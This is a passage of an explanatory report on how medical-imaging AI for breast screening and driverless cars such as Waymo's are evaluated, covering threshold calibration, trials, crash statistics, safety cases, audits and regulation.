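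Software can replace the second reader, with humans settling any disagreement between it and the first reader. In triage, the software scores every mammogram first, and the clinic assigns one reader to the low-scoring ones and two to the high-scoring ones. Software can also check mammograms that human readers have passed as clear for missed cancers.

### Why interval cancers matter

An interval cancer is one found between a negative screening result and the next screening appointment. Some were visible on the mammogram but the readers missed them, while others grew later. When radiologists in the Grampian region of Scotland reviewed the mammograms of 86 women with interval cancers, they could see the cancer clearly in only three and a possible cancer in another 15.

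Evaluations that leave out interval cancers favour radiologists, because they count only the cancers that screening found. The radiologists found all of those by definition, so software can at best match them. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with Swedish data in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*. Most of them worked at Swedish universities and hospitals, and one worked for the medical imaging company Sectra.

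In one study of three AI systems, radiologists' sensitivity was 93% for cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the mammogram, 73% for those diagnosed within 24 months, and 54% for those diagnosed within 36 months. The radiologists appeared to be better than the AI systems with shorter follow-up, but were about level with them at 36 months. But longer follow-up also counts some cancers that did not exist at the time of the mammogram. Sensitivity figures from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the follow-up periods match.

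### A preset threshold in Scotland

The clearest example of a fault found on outside data comes from NHS Grampian. Researchers there and at the University of Aberdeen tested Kheiron's software, Mia, on 55,916 mammograms from 2016 to 2019. According to *Adoption, orchestration, and deployment of artificial intelligence within the National Health Service*, the work was part of a consortium with 40 industry partners, funded by the government agency Innovate UK. Kheiron ran Mia on the images inside a secure system without seeing the women's diagnoses. Two Kheiron employees were among the authors, but the company did not control the analysis, which university data scientists carried out where it had no access.

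Kheiron supplied a preset threshold with the software and later set new thresholds for this site. The table compares them on 45,444 mammograms that Kheiron did not use to set the new thresholds. Radiologists had found 303 cancers in this group.

| | Share of women flagged | Cancers flagged, out of 303 | Women flagged for each cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 | 74 |
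| Mia, local thresholds | 13.0% | 277 | 21 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 | 9 |

A clinic that acted on every flag would have called back 48,300 of every 100,000 women at the preset threshold and 13,000 at the local thresholds. Kheiron recommends using Mia alongside human readers, so many of the flags would have gone to arbitration first. But a clinic that had to arbitrate nearly half its mammograms would save little work.

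Mia's AUC was 0.95, so it very reliably ranked women with cancer above healthy women. But its threshold was wrong for Grampian's machines. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on an older Hologic machine and had not evaluated it on the newer Hologic model that Grampian used.

A second problem appeared when the researchers tried the first local threshold. The share of women flagged jumped on four of the five machines, on different dates. Technical data stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade to the mammography machine's software. Mia itself had not changed, but it flagged between 8% and 13% of women each month before the upgrades and between 24% and 39% afterwards. The upgrades did not make the human readers less accurate. Kheiron therefore set one threshold for the old machine software and another for the new, which together produced the 13.0% in the table.

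That figure is still above the British programme's limit of 9% for recalls after both readers and arbitration. But Mia at the local thresholds flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, all of which the human readers had passed. A program that flagged 13% of women at random would have flagged about 18 of them.

The same hospital then used Mia on current patients in 2023, funded by an NHS award. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) again analysed the results separately from Kheiron, although company staff were among the authors. Mia served as a safety net for 10,889 women, flagging 1,345 whom the human readers had not recalled. Staff looked at those images again, called back 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. The researchers also simulated other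 ways of using Mia. In their main scenario, which combined the safety net with triage, the clinic would find the 11 extra cancers, call back about as many women as before and do up to 31% less reading.

This is a good result, but the hospital had paused all changes to its mammography machines during the study because it knew an upgrade could affect Mia's results. Kheiron had also advised recalibrating Mia beforehand, but the hospital didn't have time, partly because of the approvals required. It used the old thresholds, and Mia flagged 14.6% of women.

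### Three machines in Switzerland

In Grampian a wrong threshold produced too many flags. A wrong threshold can also produce too few, which is more dangerous and harder to notice. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested ProFound AI, made by the American company iCAD, on 22,673 mammograms taken on three kinds of machine in a Swiss programme. They worked at the University of St. Gallen and a regional cancer charity, and none was from iCAD.

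ProFound gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100. Blum and colleagues first chose one threshold for all the machines, then a separate one for each.

| Machine | Flagged at shared threshold | Sensitivity at shared threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Sensitivity at own threshold | Radiologists' sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 12.9% | 87.8% | 83.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 17.2% | 90.5% | 95.2% |
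| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 8.4% | 77.1% | 94.3% |

With the shared threshold, the software missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips machine. A manager who looked only at the share of women flagged might have thought the software worked best there. Separate thresholds reduced total flags by almost a third, but the software still missed eight of the 33 cancers on the Philips images. Changing the threshold cannot correct a poor ranking, and Blum and colleagues say that a clinic may have to stop using the software on such a machine.

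ProFound's licence covered all three machines. An iCAD executive told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the result, but the company has not published the details. The Philips group had only 35 cancers, including interval cancers, so the sensitivity figures are rough. The comparison with radiologists is also somewhat biased against the software, because follow-up for interval cancers lasted only one year.

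Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. This treats a percentage point of sensitivity as equal in value to a percentage point of specificity. Among these women, one point of sensitivity was 1.3 cancers and one point of specificity was about 225 healthy women. Maximising the index can therefore mean accepting up to about 173 more false alarms to find one more cancer, a trade that few screening programmes would choose. The researchers also tested the thresholds on the same mammograms they had used to choose them, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are.

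### Google's system in London

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Google's mammography system with five NHS screening services. Its authors included Google Research employees and staff from NHS hospitals and universities. The evaluation started with 115,973 old mammograms and 39 months of follow-up.

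On the old images, the system was better than the first human reader at finding cancer, with a sensitivity of 54.1% against 43.7%. Both figures are low because they include cancers discovered up to three years later. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%. The system did particularly well with women attending for the first time, who have no earlier mammogram for comparison. It would have called back 7.1% of them, against the first reader's 11.8%, and found at least as many cancers.

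Kelly and colleagues then connected the system to two London services and ran it on 9,266 new cases, without letting it influence anyone's care. They had set the thresholds using data from around 2016, and this test took place in 2023. Within about two weeks they saw that the system was flagging too many women, so they raised the thresholds.

| | System, first period | First reader, first period | System, after adjustment | First reader, after adjustment |
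|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

They had aimed to keep the system within two percentage points of the first reader. The first service narrowly met that target, but the second was still more than five points away. The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and new images.

Kelly and colleagues think that changes in the machines, the readers' habits and the mix of patients all contributed. In the old data, the system had already flagged 10.9% of women on Hologic's Selenia Dimensions, the model Grampian used, compared with 6.3% on an older Hologic machine. Two unrelated companies' products flagged too many women on the same newer machine, which suggests that the problem is not unique to Kheiron.

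### How much do machines differ?

One careful calibration might be enough for a whole country if every clinic used the same settings. In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) checked whether British clinics do. The team, medical physicists at three British hospital trusts and a Dutch screening centre, collected technical data on 498 mammography machines from 28 of the 35 physics departments they approached.

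The survey covered seven models of machine, each running between two and seven versions of the manufacturer's software. Siemens machines used 80% to 150% of the standard X-ray dose, and one clinic had image processing settings that no other Siemens machine in the survey shared. Among 26 Hologic machines that one department had followed since 2011, up to six software versions were in use at the same time. Some versions lasted a year or two, and one was still in use after ten years.

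Mackenzie and colleagues did not run any AI on these machines, and many of the differences may be harmless. But Schurz and colleagues estimated how much the manufacturer alone can matter. They set the thresholds for each of their three AI systems on images from one manufacturer, then applied them to images from another. With thresholds set on Philips images, the systems found 13% to 33% fewer cancers on GE images than they would have with the right thresholds. With thresholds set on GE images, they found 11% to 33% more cancers on Philips images, but false alarms rose by 63% to 442%.

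In that study, the systems tended to score Philips images too high for a GE threshold, whereas in Switzerland ProFound scored Philips images too low. A clinic therefore can't work out the necessary correction from the machine's manufacturer. It has to test the particular combination of AI product, machine and settings it plans to use.

### What an average AUC means for a buyer

The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of AI reading mammograms alone, covering 1.2 million examinations. The pooled AUC was 0.890, which means the software would rank a woman with cancer above one without cancer in 89% of pairs. The researchers work at a medical university in Romania and have developed their own mammogram classifier.

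The 95% confidence interval for the average AUC across programmes was 0.858 to 0.915. The prediction interval, which gives the range in which the AUC of a new study would probably fall, was 0.731 to 0.960. This is more relevant to a buyer with one programme.

The prediction interval is wider because it includes the real differences between studies as well as the uncertainty about their average. Ciurescu and colleagues calculated it on the logit scale, where an AUC of *A* becomes ln(*A*/(1 − *A*)). On that scale the average is about 2.09. The variance between studies is 0.233, and the confidence interval implies a variance of about 0.018 for the average itself. With a multiplier of 2.18 for a sample of this size, the interval is

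2.09 ± 2.18 × √(0.233 + 0.018) ≈ 2.09 ± 1.09.

Converting 1.00 and 3.18 back from log-odds gives a range of 0.731 to 0.960. Nearly all the width of that range comes from the 0.233, which reflects differences between programmes. More studies would make the average more precise but would not reduce those differences.

At the bottom of that range, software would rank the healthy woman higher in 27% of pairs, and at the top in 4%. A single product may not vary this much, because the studies differ in their products, patients, machines and follow-up. The four European studies had similar results, with an average of 0.928. But Ciurescu and colleagues caution against giving this similarity much weight, since several of those studies tested products developed on European data. They also found no sign that accuracy had improved between 2019 and 2025.

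The review has weaknesses of its own. Its first search through titles and abstracts found only 18 of the 24 eligible studies among them, and the authors found the rest by other routes. They report this and advise readers to give more weight to sensitivity and specificity than to the AUC. Across nine studies, sensitivity averaged 73.3% and specificity 92.4%. These averages are also hard to interpret because three studies matched the threshold to human specificity, two chose the threshold that did best on their own test data, and four used the vendor's or the software's own setting.

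Systems with similar AUCs can differ widely in how many cancers they find. In 2020 Mattie Salim and colleagues ran three commercial systems on the same Swedish mammograms. The best had an AUC of 0.956 and the second 0.922. At the radiologists' specificity, the three systems' sensitivities were 81.9%, 67.0% and 67.4%, so the best would have found about 15 more of every 100 cancers than the others for the same number of false alarms. The AUC can make such a difference look small because it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no clinic would use. The versions tested are now years out of date, so the results can't be used to rank current versions.

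### The favourable evidence

The strongest evidence in favour of AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial that Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Researchers at Lund University and elsewhere ran the trial with funding from the Swedish Cancer Society, the country's regional cancer centres and the government. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas for them.

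The main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, or about 82 cancers against 93. The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than usual. The interval's upper limit, an 18% higher rate, narrowly meets that standard. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening is unlikely to be appreciably worse, but can't show that the screening prevents interval cancers.

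Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, while specificity was 98.5% in both. Ciurescu and colleagues give the cancers found at screening as 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women, so the sensitivities follow almost exactly:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5% and 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74.0%.

Sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4% if AI had left the interval cancer rate at 1.76, because screening found more cancers. Some of those extra cancers might never have harmed the women (overdiagnosis). Higher sensitivity is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the women benefited. The interval cancers in the AI group did tend to be less serious, with 75 invasive ones against 89.

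Radiologists did 44% less screen reading in the AI group, which matters in countries that are short of radiologists. The women attended screening in 2021 and 2022, and the results describe one product as it was then, in one country, with a radiologist reading every mammogram. Ciurescu and colleagues summarize two other prospective studies that also found more cancers with AI. The increase was 4% in a Swedish study that replaced one of two radiologists with AI, and 13.8% in a Korean study that gave AI support to single readers.

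*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (2025) has the most data, with just over a million mammography examinations from ten centres in Norway's national screening programme between 2004 and 2021. The 3% of examinations with the highest scores included 81.5% of the cancers found at screening and 19.0% of the interval cancers, or about one cancer for every six examinations flagged. The 70% with the lowest scores included 107 of the 5,977 cancers found at screening, or 1.8%. A clinic that relied on the software alone to clear those examinations would have missed these cancers, but one that still had one radiologist read each examination could have found some.

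Setting thresholds this way avoids the problem that arose in Grampian. If a clinic flags the top 3% of scores, it will flag 3% of women however the machine affects the scores. But the researchers could rank the examinations only because they already had all of them. A clinic has to decide whether to flag each woman as she comes in, using a cut-off based on earlier patients, and an upgrade can suddenly make that cut-off wrong.

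An external test on a Canadian screening population, published in 2025, found an AUC of 0.93, close to the top of the prediction interval. This result shows that a product can do well far from where its developers built it. Ciurescu and colleagues note that accuracy fell in women with denser breasts, whose cancers radiologists also find harder to see.

### What regulators require before sale

Most mammography AI reaches the American market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For software that helps radiologists find cancer, the main evidence is usually a reader study. Radiologists interpret old mammograms with and without the software, and the maker compares their accuracy. The maker chooses the images and runs or commissions the study, and FDA staff review the results.

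A reader study can show that software helps radiologists under test conditions, but it is a poor guide to how many women a clinic will call back. A random sample of 300 screening mammograms would contain only two or three cancers, so makers add many more cancer cases, and the set no longer resembles an ordinary clinic's patients. Ciurescu and colleagues cite a review that found FDA clearances for mammography AI relied mainly on such retrospective studies rather than on patient outcomes. Derek Nguyen, a radiologist at Duke University, told Healthcare in Europe that the FDA does not require makers to validate their software on diverse datasets.

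In the EU, software that informs a diagnosis normally needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products and that the maker usually pays. The Medical Device Regulation requires the maker to write a clinical evaluation. This can draw on the maker's own studies, on published research or on data about an equivalent device. The notified body assesses the evaluation and the company's quality controls, and the maker can then put the CE mark on its product. It must go on collecting evidence once the product is in use. (The EU AI Act adds further duties.)

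Both systems involve an outside reviewer, but the reviewer mostly examines evidence the maker has gathered. Neither normally tests the software on each clinic's machines. Mia and ProFound both had the CE mark when the problems in Scotland and Switzerland were discovered.

Screening programmes can require more evidence than regulators do. In 2022 a review for the UK National Screening Committee, which advises the government, found too little evidence to introduce AI into routine breast screening. The gaps it listed included the effect on interval cancers and the performance of preset thresholds.

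### Which findings needed an independent evaluator?

A clinic can find out from its own data whether a product flags too many women. It counts the flags and compares them with the number of women its own readers recall, without needing to know who has cancer. In London this took about two weeks, and Google's employees helped to find the problem and publish it, which is evidence that developers can see faults in their own products and admit to them. In Grampian, Kheiron itself set the new thresholds once it had suitable images, and the university researchers checked them on separate images.

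Finding that a product misses cancers is harder. The number of flags on the Philips machine looked reassuring, and the researchers found the misses only when they linked the scores to later diagnoses. A developer with access to those diagnoses could have done the same analysis. But a single clinic would need years to record enough cancer cases, so a national programme is better placed to do it, whether or not it counts as independent.

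Comparisons between products need an evaluator with no stake in any of them. A company has little reason to pay for a test in which it may come last, and even less to publish the result. It could also improve its ranking, perhaps in good faith, by choosing a favourable threshold or follow-up period. Schurz and colleagues used a Swedish platform that hospitals, researchers and regional cancer centres had set up to compare and calibrate AI systems on the same images. This kind of arrangement gives the evaluator its own data and rules.

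Public funding removed one source of pressure on the MASAI trial, but its credibility also comes from random assignment, a main outcome fixed in advance and a sample of more than 100,000 women. A company-funded trial with the same safeguards would be much more informative than an independent test on a few hundred old images.

The machine upgrades in Grampian caused a different kind of problem, because no single organisation's product was at fault. Hologic changed its images in a way that did not trouble human readers, Kheiron had no control over the upgrade, and the hospital had no reason to expect the upgrade to affect Mia. Mackenzie and colleagues want independent tests of how well AI products perform after changes like this, as well as monitoring throughout a product's life. They also point out that a clinic sometimes cannot reverse an upgrade, so it would be safer to test the AI on the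 new images before upgrading every machine.

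## Who checks that a driverless car is safe?

Researchers can test a mammogram model on ten-year-old images, because nothing the model does can change what the images show. A driverless car is harder to test on old recordings. If it brakes earlier than the car that made the recording, the drivers behind it will react differently, and the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Fatal crashes are also so rare that a company's cars can drive for years before anyone knows how they compare with human drivers.

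A car is "driverless" here if software does all the driving, at least in certain places and weather, and nobody on board has to watch the road. Engineers call this Level 4 automation. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest such service in the United States. Level 2 systems also steer and brake, but a human driver must supervise them constantly. The "Full Self-Driving" software that Tesla sells to car owners is a Level 2 system, despite its name.

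### Approval before launch, or correction afterwards

The table compares four sets of rules.

| Rules | Who produces the evidence | Who examines it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | The maker, including its crash reports | The national road safety regulator | Mostly after the cars are on the road |
| California | The company, in permit applications and crash reports | Two state agencies | Before testing and before commercial service, then when problems arise |
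| UN and EU type approval | The maker, plus tests by the authority or its appointed tester | A national approval authority | Before sale, with reports from the maker afterwards |
| Britain (full system due in 2027) | The company | The government, and official inspectors after incidents | Before authorisation and throughout use |

In every case, the company supplies most of the evidence. The rules differ mainly in whether anyone else examines it before the car drives on public roads.

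Under American federal law, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and they need no government approval before putting a car on the road. Aviation is stricter, since the FAA has to certify an aircraft first. The car standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none of them tests how well software drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly acts later, by investigating defects and seeking recalls, which for driverless cars usually mean software updates.

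Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, under its Standing General Order. They don't have to report how far their cars drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, studied these reports. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't work out how often other companies' cars crash per mile.

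Federal regulators are moving to loosen equipment rules for driverless cars. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said the agency would "absolutely" consider letting these cars omit steering wheels, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). The Department of Transportation has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.

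The US government is working on requirements for how driverless cars behave in traffic, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill from early 2026, would require makers to prepare a safety case, a document explained below. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) describes a narrower bill from July that would set national standards to stop driverless cars from getting in the way of emergency crews.

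California also requires its own permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and running a commercial service. The California Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may carry passengers. In a filing to the commission, Waymo reported more than 450,000 driverless trips a week in four states and pointed to its own "robust and ongoing safety readiness evaluations".

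Europe and Japan use type approval, in which an authority must approve a design before the maker can sell it. Countries that apply the same UN vehicle regulation recognise each other's approvals. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while the driver stays ready to take over. EU rules from 2022 extend type approval to cars with no driver at all, though they initially limited each type to 1,500 vehicles a year. The maker hands over its hazard analysis, its test results and a description of how it manages safety. The authority or an outside tester called a "technical service", which the maker usually pays, audits this material and runs tests on a track and on public roads.

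In January 2026 a UN working party agreed the text of a global regulation for automated driving systems. It combines an audit of the maker's safety management, an assessment of its safety case, physical tests, and monitoring once the cars are in use.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the government responsible for authorising cars as self-driving. A car must meet the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", which is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A company must accept legal responsibility for how the car drives. Official inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame. A company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information. The full system is due to start in the second half of 2027, but companies can run trial passenger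 services under permits before then.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out in 2016 what road testing alone could prove. In the United States, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles of driving in 2013. As Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, explain, the easiest case to calculate is a fleet that has no deaths at all. If deaths occur at a rate of *λ* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is about e^(−*λn*). To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, this chance must be no more than 5% at the human rate, which gives

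*n* = −ln(0.05)/*λ* ≈ 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

In 2016, driving 275 million miles seemed out of reach, because a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed about 12.5 years. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 200 million in February, so the fleet was adding about 16 million miles a month and probably passed 275 million in early July.

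This does not settle the question, because the calculation assumes no deaths, and each death raises the mileage needed. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but the national figure counts every death regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one.

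| Deaths in crashes involving the fleet | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

A good fleet can also fail this test through bad luck. If its true death rate were half the human rate, it would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. At a tenth of the human rate, the chance would be 74%.

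The national rate is also a poor comparison for Waymo, because it includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles, while Waymo has driven mainly on city streets. Waymo's total combines miles driven by many versions of its software, so miles from 2024 are weaker evidence about an update released last week. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths, and it doesn't publish them as a separate category.

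Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating it to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take about 46 years at Waymo's pace in early 2026.

Some safety researchers disagree with the calculation's starting assumption. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for system safety specialists, one researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if we knew nothing about it except its mileage. The researcher argues that nobody would build a driverless car without taking many precautions first, so it is more realistic to calculate how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had.

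An invented example shows the difference this makes. Suppose that before launch we think there is a 90% chance that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and a 10% chance that it is twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance that it is the safer kind rises to

0.9e^(−0.109) / (0.9e^(−0.109) + 0.1e^(−2.18)) ≈ 98.6%.

Someone who started at 50% confidence would reach only 89%. Prior confidence can therefore replace a lot of test driving, but somebody has to check where the 90% came from. If it came from the developer's own tests, we are relying on self-review again.

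Less serious crashes are easier to study because they are more common. At the national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it was no worse than human drivers. For reported crashes of any kind, it would need 1.6 million miles without a crash. A company with tens of millions of miles can therefore compare its crash rate directly with that of human drivers, even though no large fleet will avoid crashes altogether.

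### Waymo's crash record

Waymo employees led by Kristofer Kusano published two such comparisons in a peer-reviewed journal, the first in 2024. The second, in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest improvement in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims, and IIHS did its own analysis. Waymo also keeps an up-to-date public page of results.

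| Comparison | Driverless miles | Compared with | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Published human crash rates | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer injury crashes |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | About 25 million | Insurance claims against human drivers | 88% fewer property damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Police records, adjusted for where Waymo drives | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with a serious injury or death |
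| IIHS, 2026 | About 50 million | Human drivers in the same areas, 2021–2024 | 68% fewer crashes that people would report, 81% fewer injury crashes |

Chance is unlikely to explain these results. Waymo's 95% figure is based on three crashes, compared with the 58 expected of human drivers. A true average of up to about nine crashes could plausibly produce a count of three, and nine would still be 85% fewer than 58. But the count of three may be too low, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" in this category if it can't get the police report in time.

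The choice of human benchmark greatly affects how safe a driverless car looks. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and the company gives the human rate as 3.77. Kalra and Paddock's national figure is 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, which would make Waymo look barely better than people. Most of the gap comes from reasonable adjustments in Waymo's benchmark, which excludes freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, and allows for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

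It also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. When two human drivers collide, both vehicles belong to the human group, but a Waymo usually collides with a vehicle outside its fleet. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Counting crashes would therefore make the human crash rate look 44% lower than it should in this comparison.

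Each of these choices is defensible, but Waymo made them, so it matters that IIHS got a similar result with its own method. Companies must report even trivial bumps, and 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. IIHS read the reports from several companies, removed duplicates, and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, 22% met that standard, including 64 that involved driverless Waymos. Waymo's crash rate ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven much less. In San Francisco, the rate was 35% lower.

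IIHS was independent of Waymo's money, management and assumptions, but it still relied on companies' crash reports and Waymo's mileage data. The insurance study relies less on company reporting, because claims come from people who have a reason to complain. Even compared only with drivers of recent cars, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so newer vehicles don't explain its advantage.

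The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. They also often travel empty, so fewer people are on board to get hurt. Waymo replies that airbags go off even in empty cars, and that crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is a good answer to the second limit, but it doesn't address the lack of freeway driving.

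*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares types of crash, which doesn't require the missing mileage. If one type falls by more than crashes in general, its share of the total must fall too. The method works for every company, but it can't show whether a fleet crashes often or rarely. In Waymo's own figures, intersection collisions account for about 8% of its injury crashes, compared with 39% of those expected of human drivers. Rear-end collisions account for 48%, compared with 17%.

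Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the city streets where they operate. But crash rates don't capture dangerous behavior that hasn't yet caused a crash, such as driving past a school bus while children are getting off.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is meant to deal with dangers before anyone gets hurt. The developer starts with a broad claim, such as "this car is safe enough to carry passengers in Austin", and breaks it into claims small enough to support with evidence.

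One of the smaller claims might be that the car will not pass a school bus that is loading or unloading. The argument could be that the car recognises the bus's flashing lights, stops in time, and stays stopped until the lights go off. Each step needs its own evidence, perhaps from a test track, a simulator or the road.

UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for a driverless product should contain. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard lists many hazards and topics that a company must either address in its safety case or explain leaving out. This helps with shared blind spots, because the list includes things that a team may never have considered. The standard sets no pass mark and doesn't tell companies which sensors or tests to use.

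An independent assessor reads the safety case and looks for weaknesses. For the school bus claim, the assessor might ask whether the tests included buses that stopped for several minutes, or a bus partly hidden by a truck. If the evidence comes from a simulator, the assessor would ask how well the simulator matches real roads. The assessor also checks that someone has looked for evidence against each claim.

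UL 4600 also calls for the developer to keep measuring whether its claims hold once the cars are on the road. A single Waymo driving past a school bus would be evidence against the claim above, even if nobody was hurt, and should prompt the company to revisit the argument.

Under UL 4600, the assessor must be independent of the people who wrote the safety case but can work for the same company. A developer can therefore follow the standard without a third-party audit.

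### What Waymo's outside auditors checked

Waymo has commissioned several audits from TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, and announced in November 2025 that two more were complete (Waymo, 2025). One covered how Waymo writes, manages and assesses its safety case. The auditors read policy documents and interviewed staff to check whether staff followed the policies. They concluded that the process met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for safety cases, and guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body.

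This audit covered Waymo's procedure for making and checking safety claims. It can show that the procedure is sensible, but Waymo's account doesn't describe the auditors testing whether particular claims about the cars were true.

The other audit covered remote assistance, in which staff help when a car cannot determine how to proceed. TÜV SÜD spent several days watching the staff at work and confirmed that the programme followed another of the consortium's guides. Waymo says the car stays in control throughout.

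In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the engineer Koopman argues that one human input can be enough to make a remote worker a driver, even if that worker has no accelerator, and that a car could count as Level 2 while it is asking for help. An audit against industry guidance can't resolve this, because the disagreement is partly about whether the guidance describes the remote worker's job correctly.

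An earlier audit came closer to testing the cars themselves. In 2024, TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's programme for working with police and fire crews. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024), TÜV SÜD staff took part in closed-course tests and confirmed that the cars could recognise officers' instructions. Waymo (2024) called the programme the first of its kind that a third party had validated against industry best practice. In the same announcement, Waymo's head of safety best practices said the company had spent years helping to shape those practices.

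Two years later, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, partly because cars failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled them to (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). An outside auditor had earlier examined this ability and found it satisfactory.

The audit may still have been accurate. Waymo changed its software many times in between, and recognising a signal is not the same as obeying it for as long as necessary. A short series of tests can also easily miss rare failures. Suppose a car disobeys one signal in 100 (an invented figure). It would have a 61% chance of passing 50 tests in a row, but a fleet that met officers hundreds of times a week would soon disobey one. An audit like this can catch a car that generally ignores police officers, but is much less likely to catch one that occasionally stops obeying a signal too soon.

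### Uber's fatal test crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver at the wheel was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, published its report in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded its record of her movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do to prevent false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in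 automatic emergency braking to avoid conflicts with its own system.

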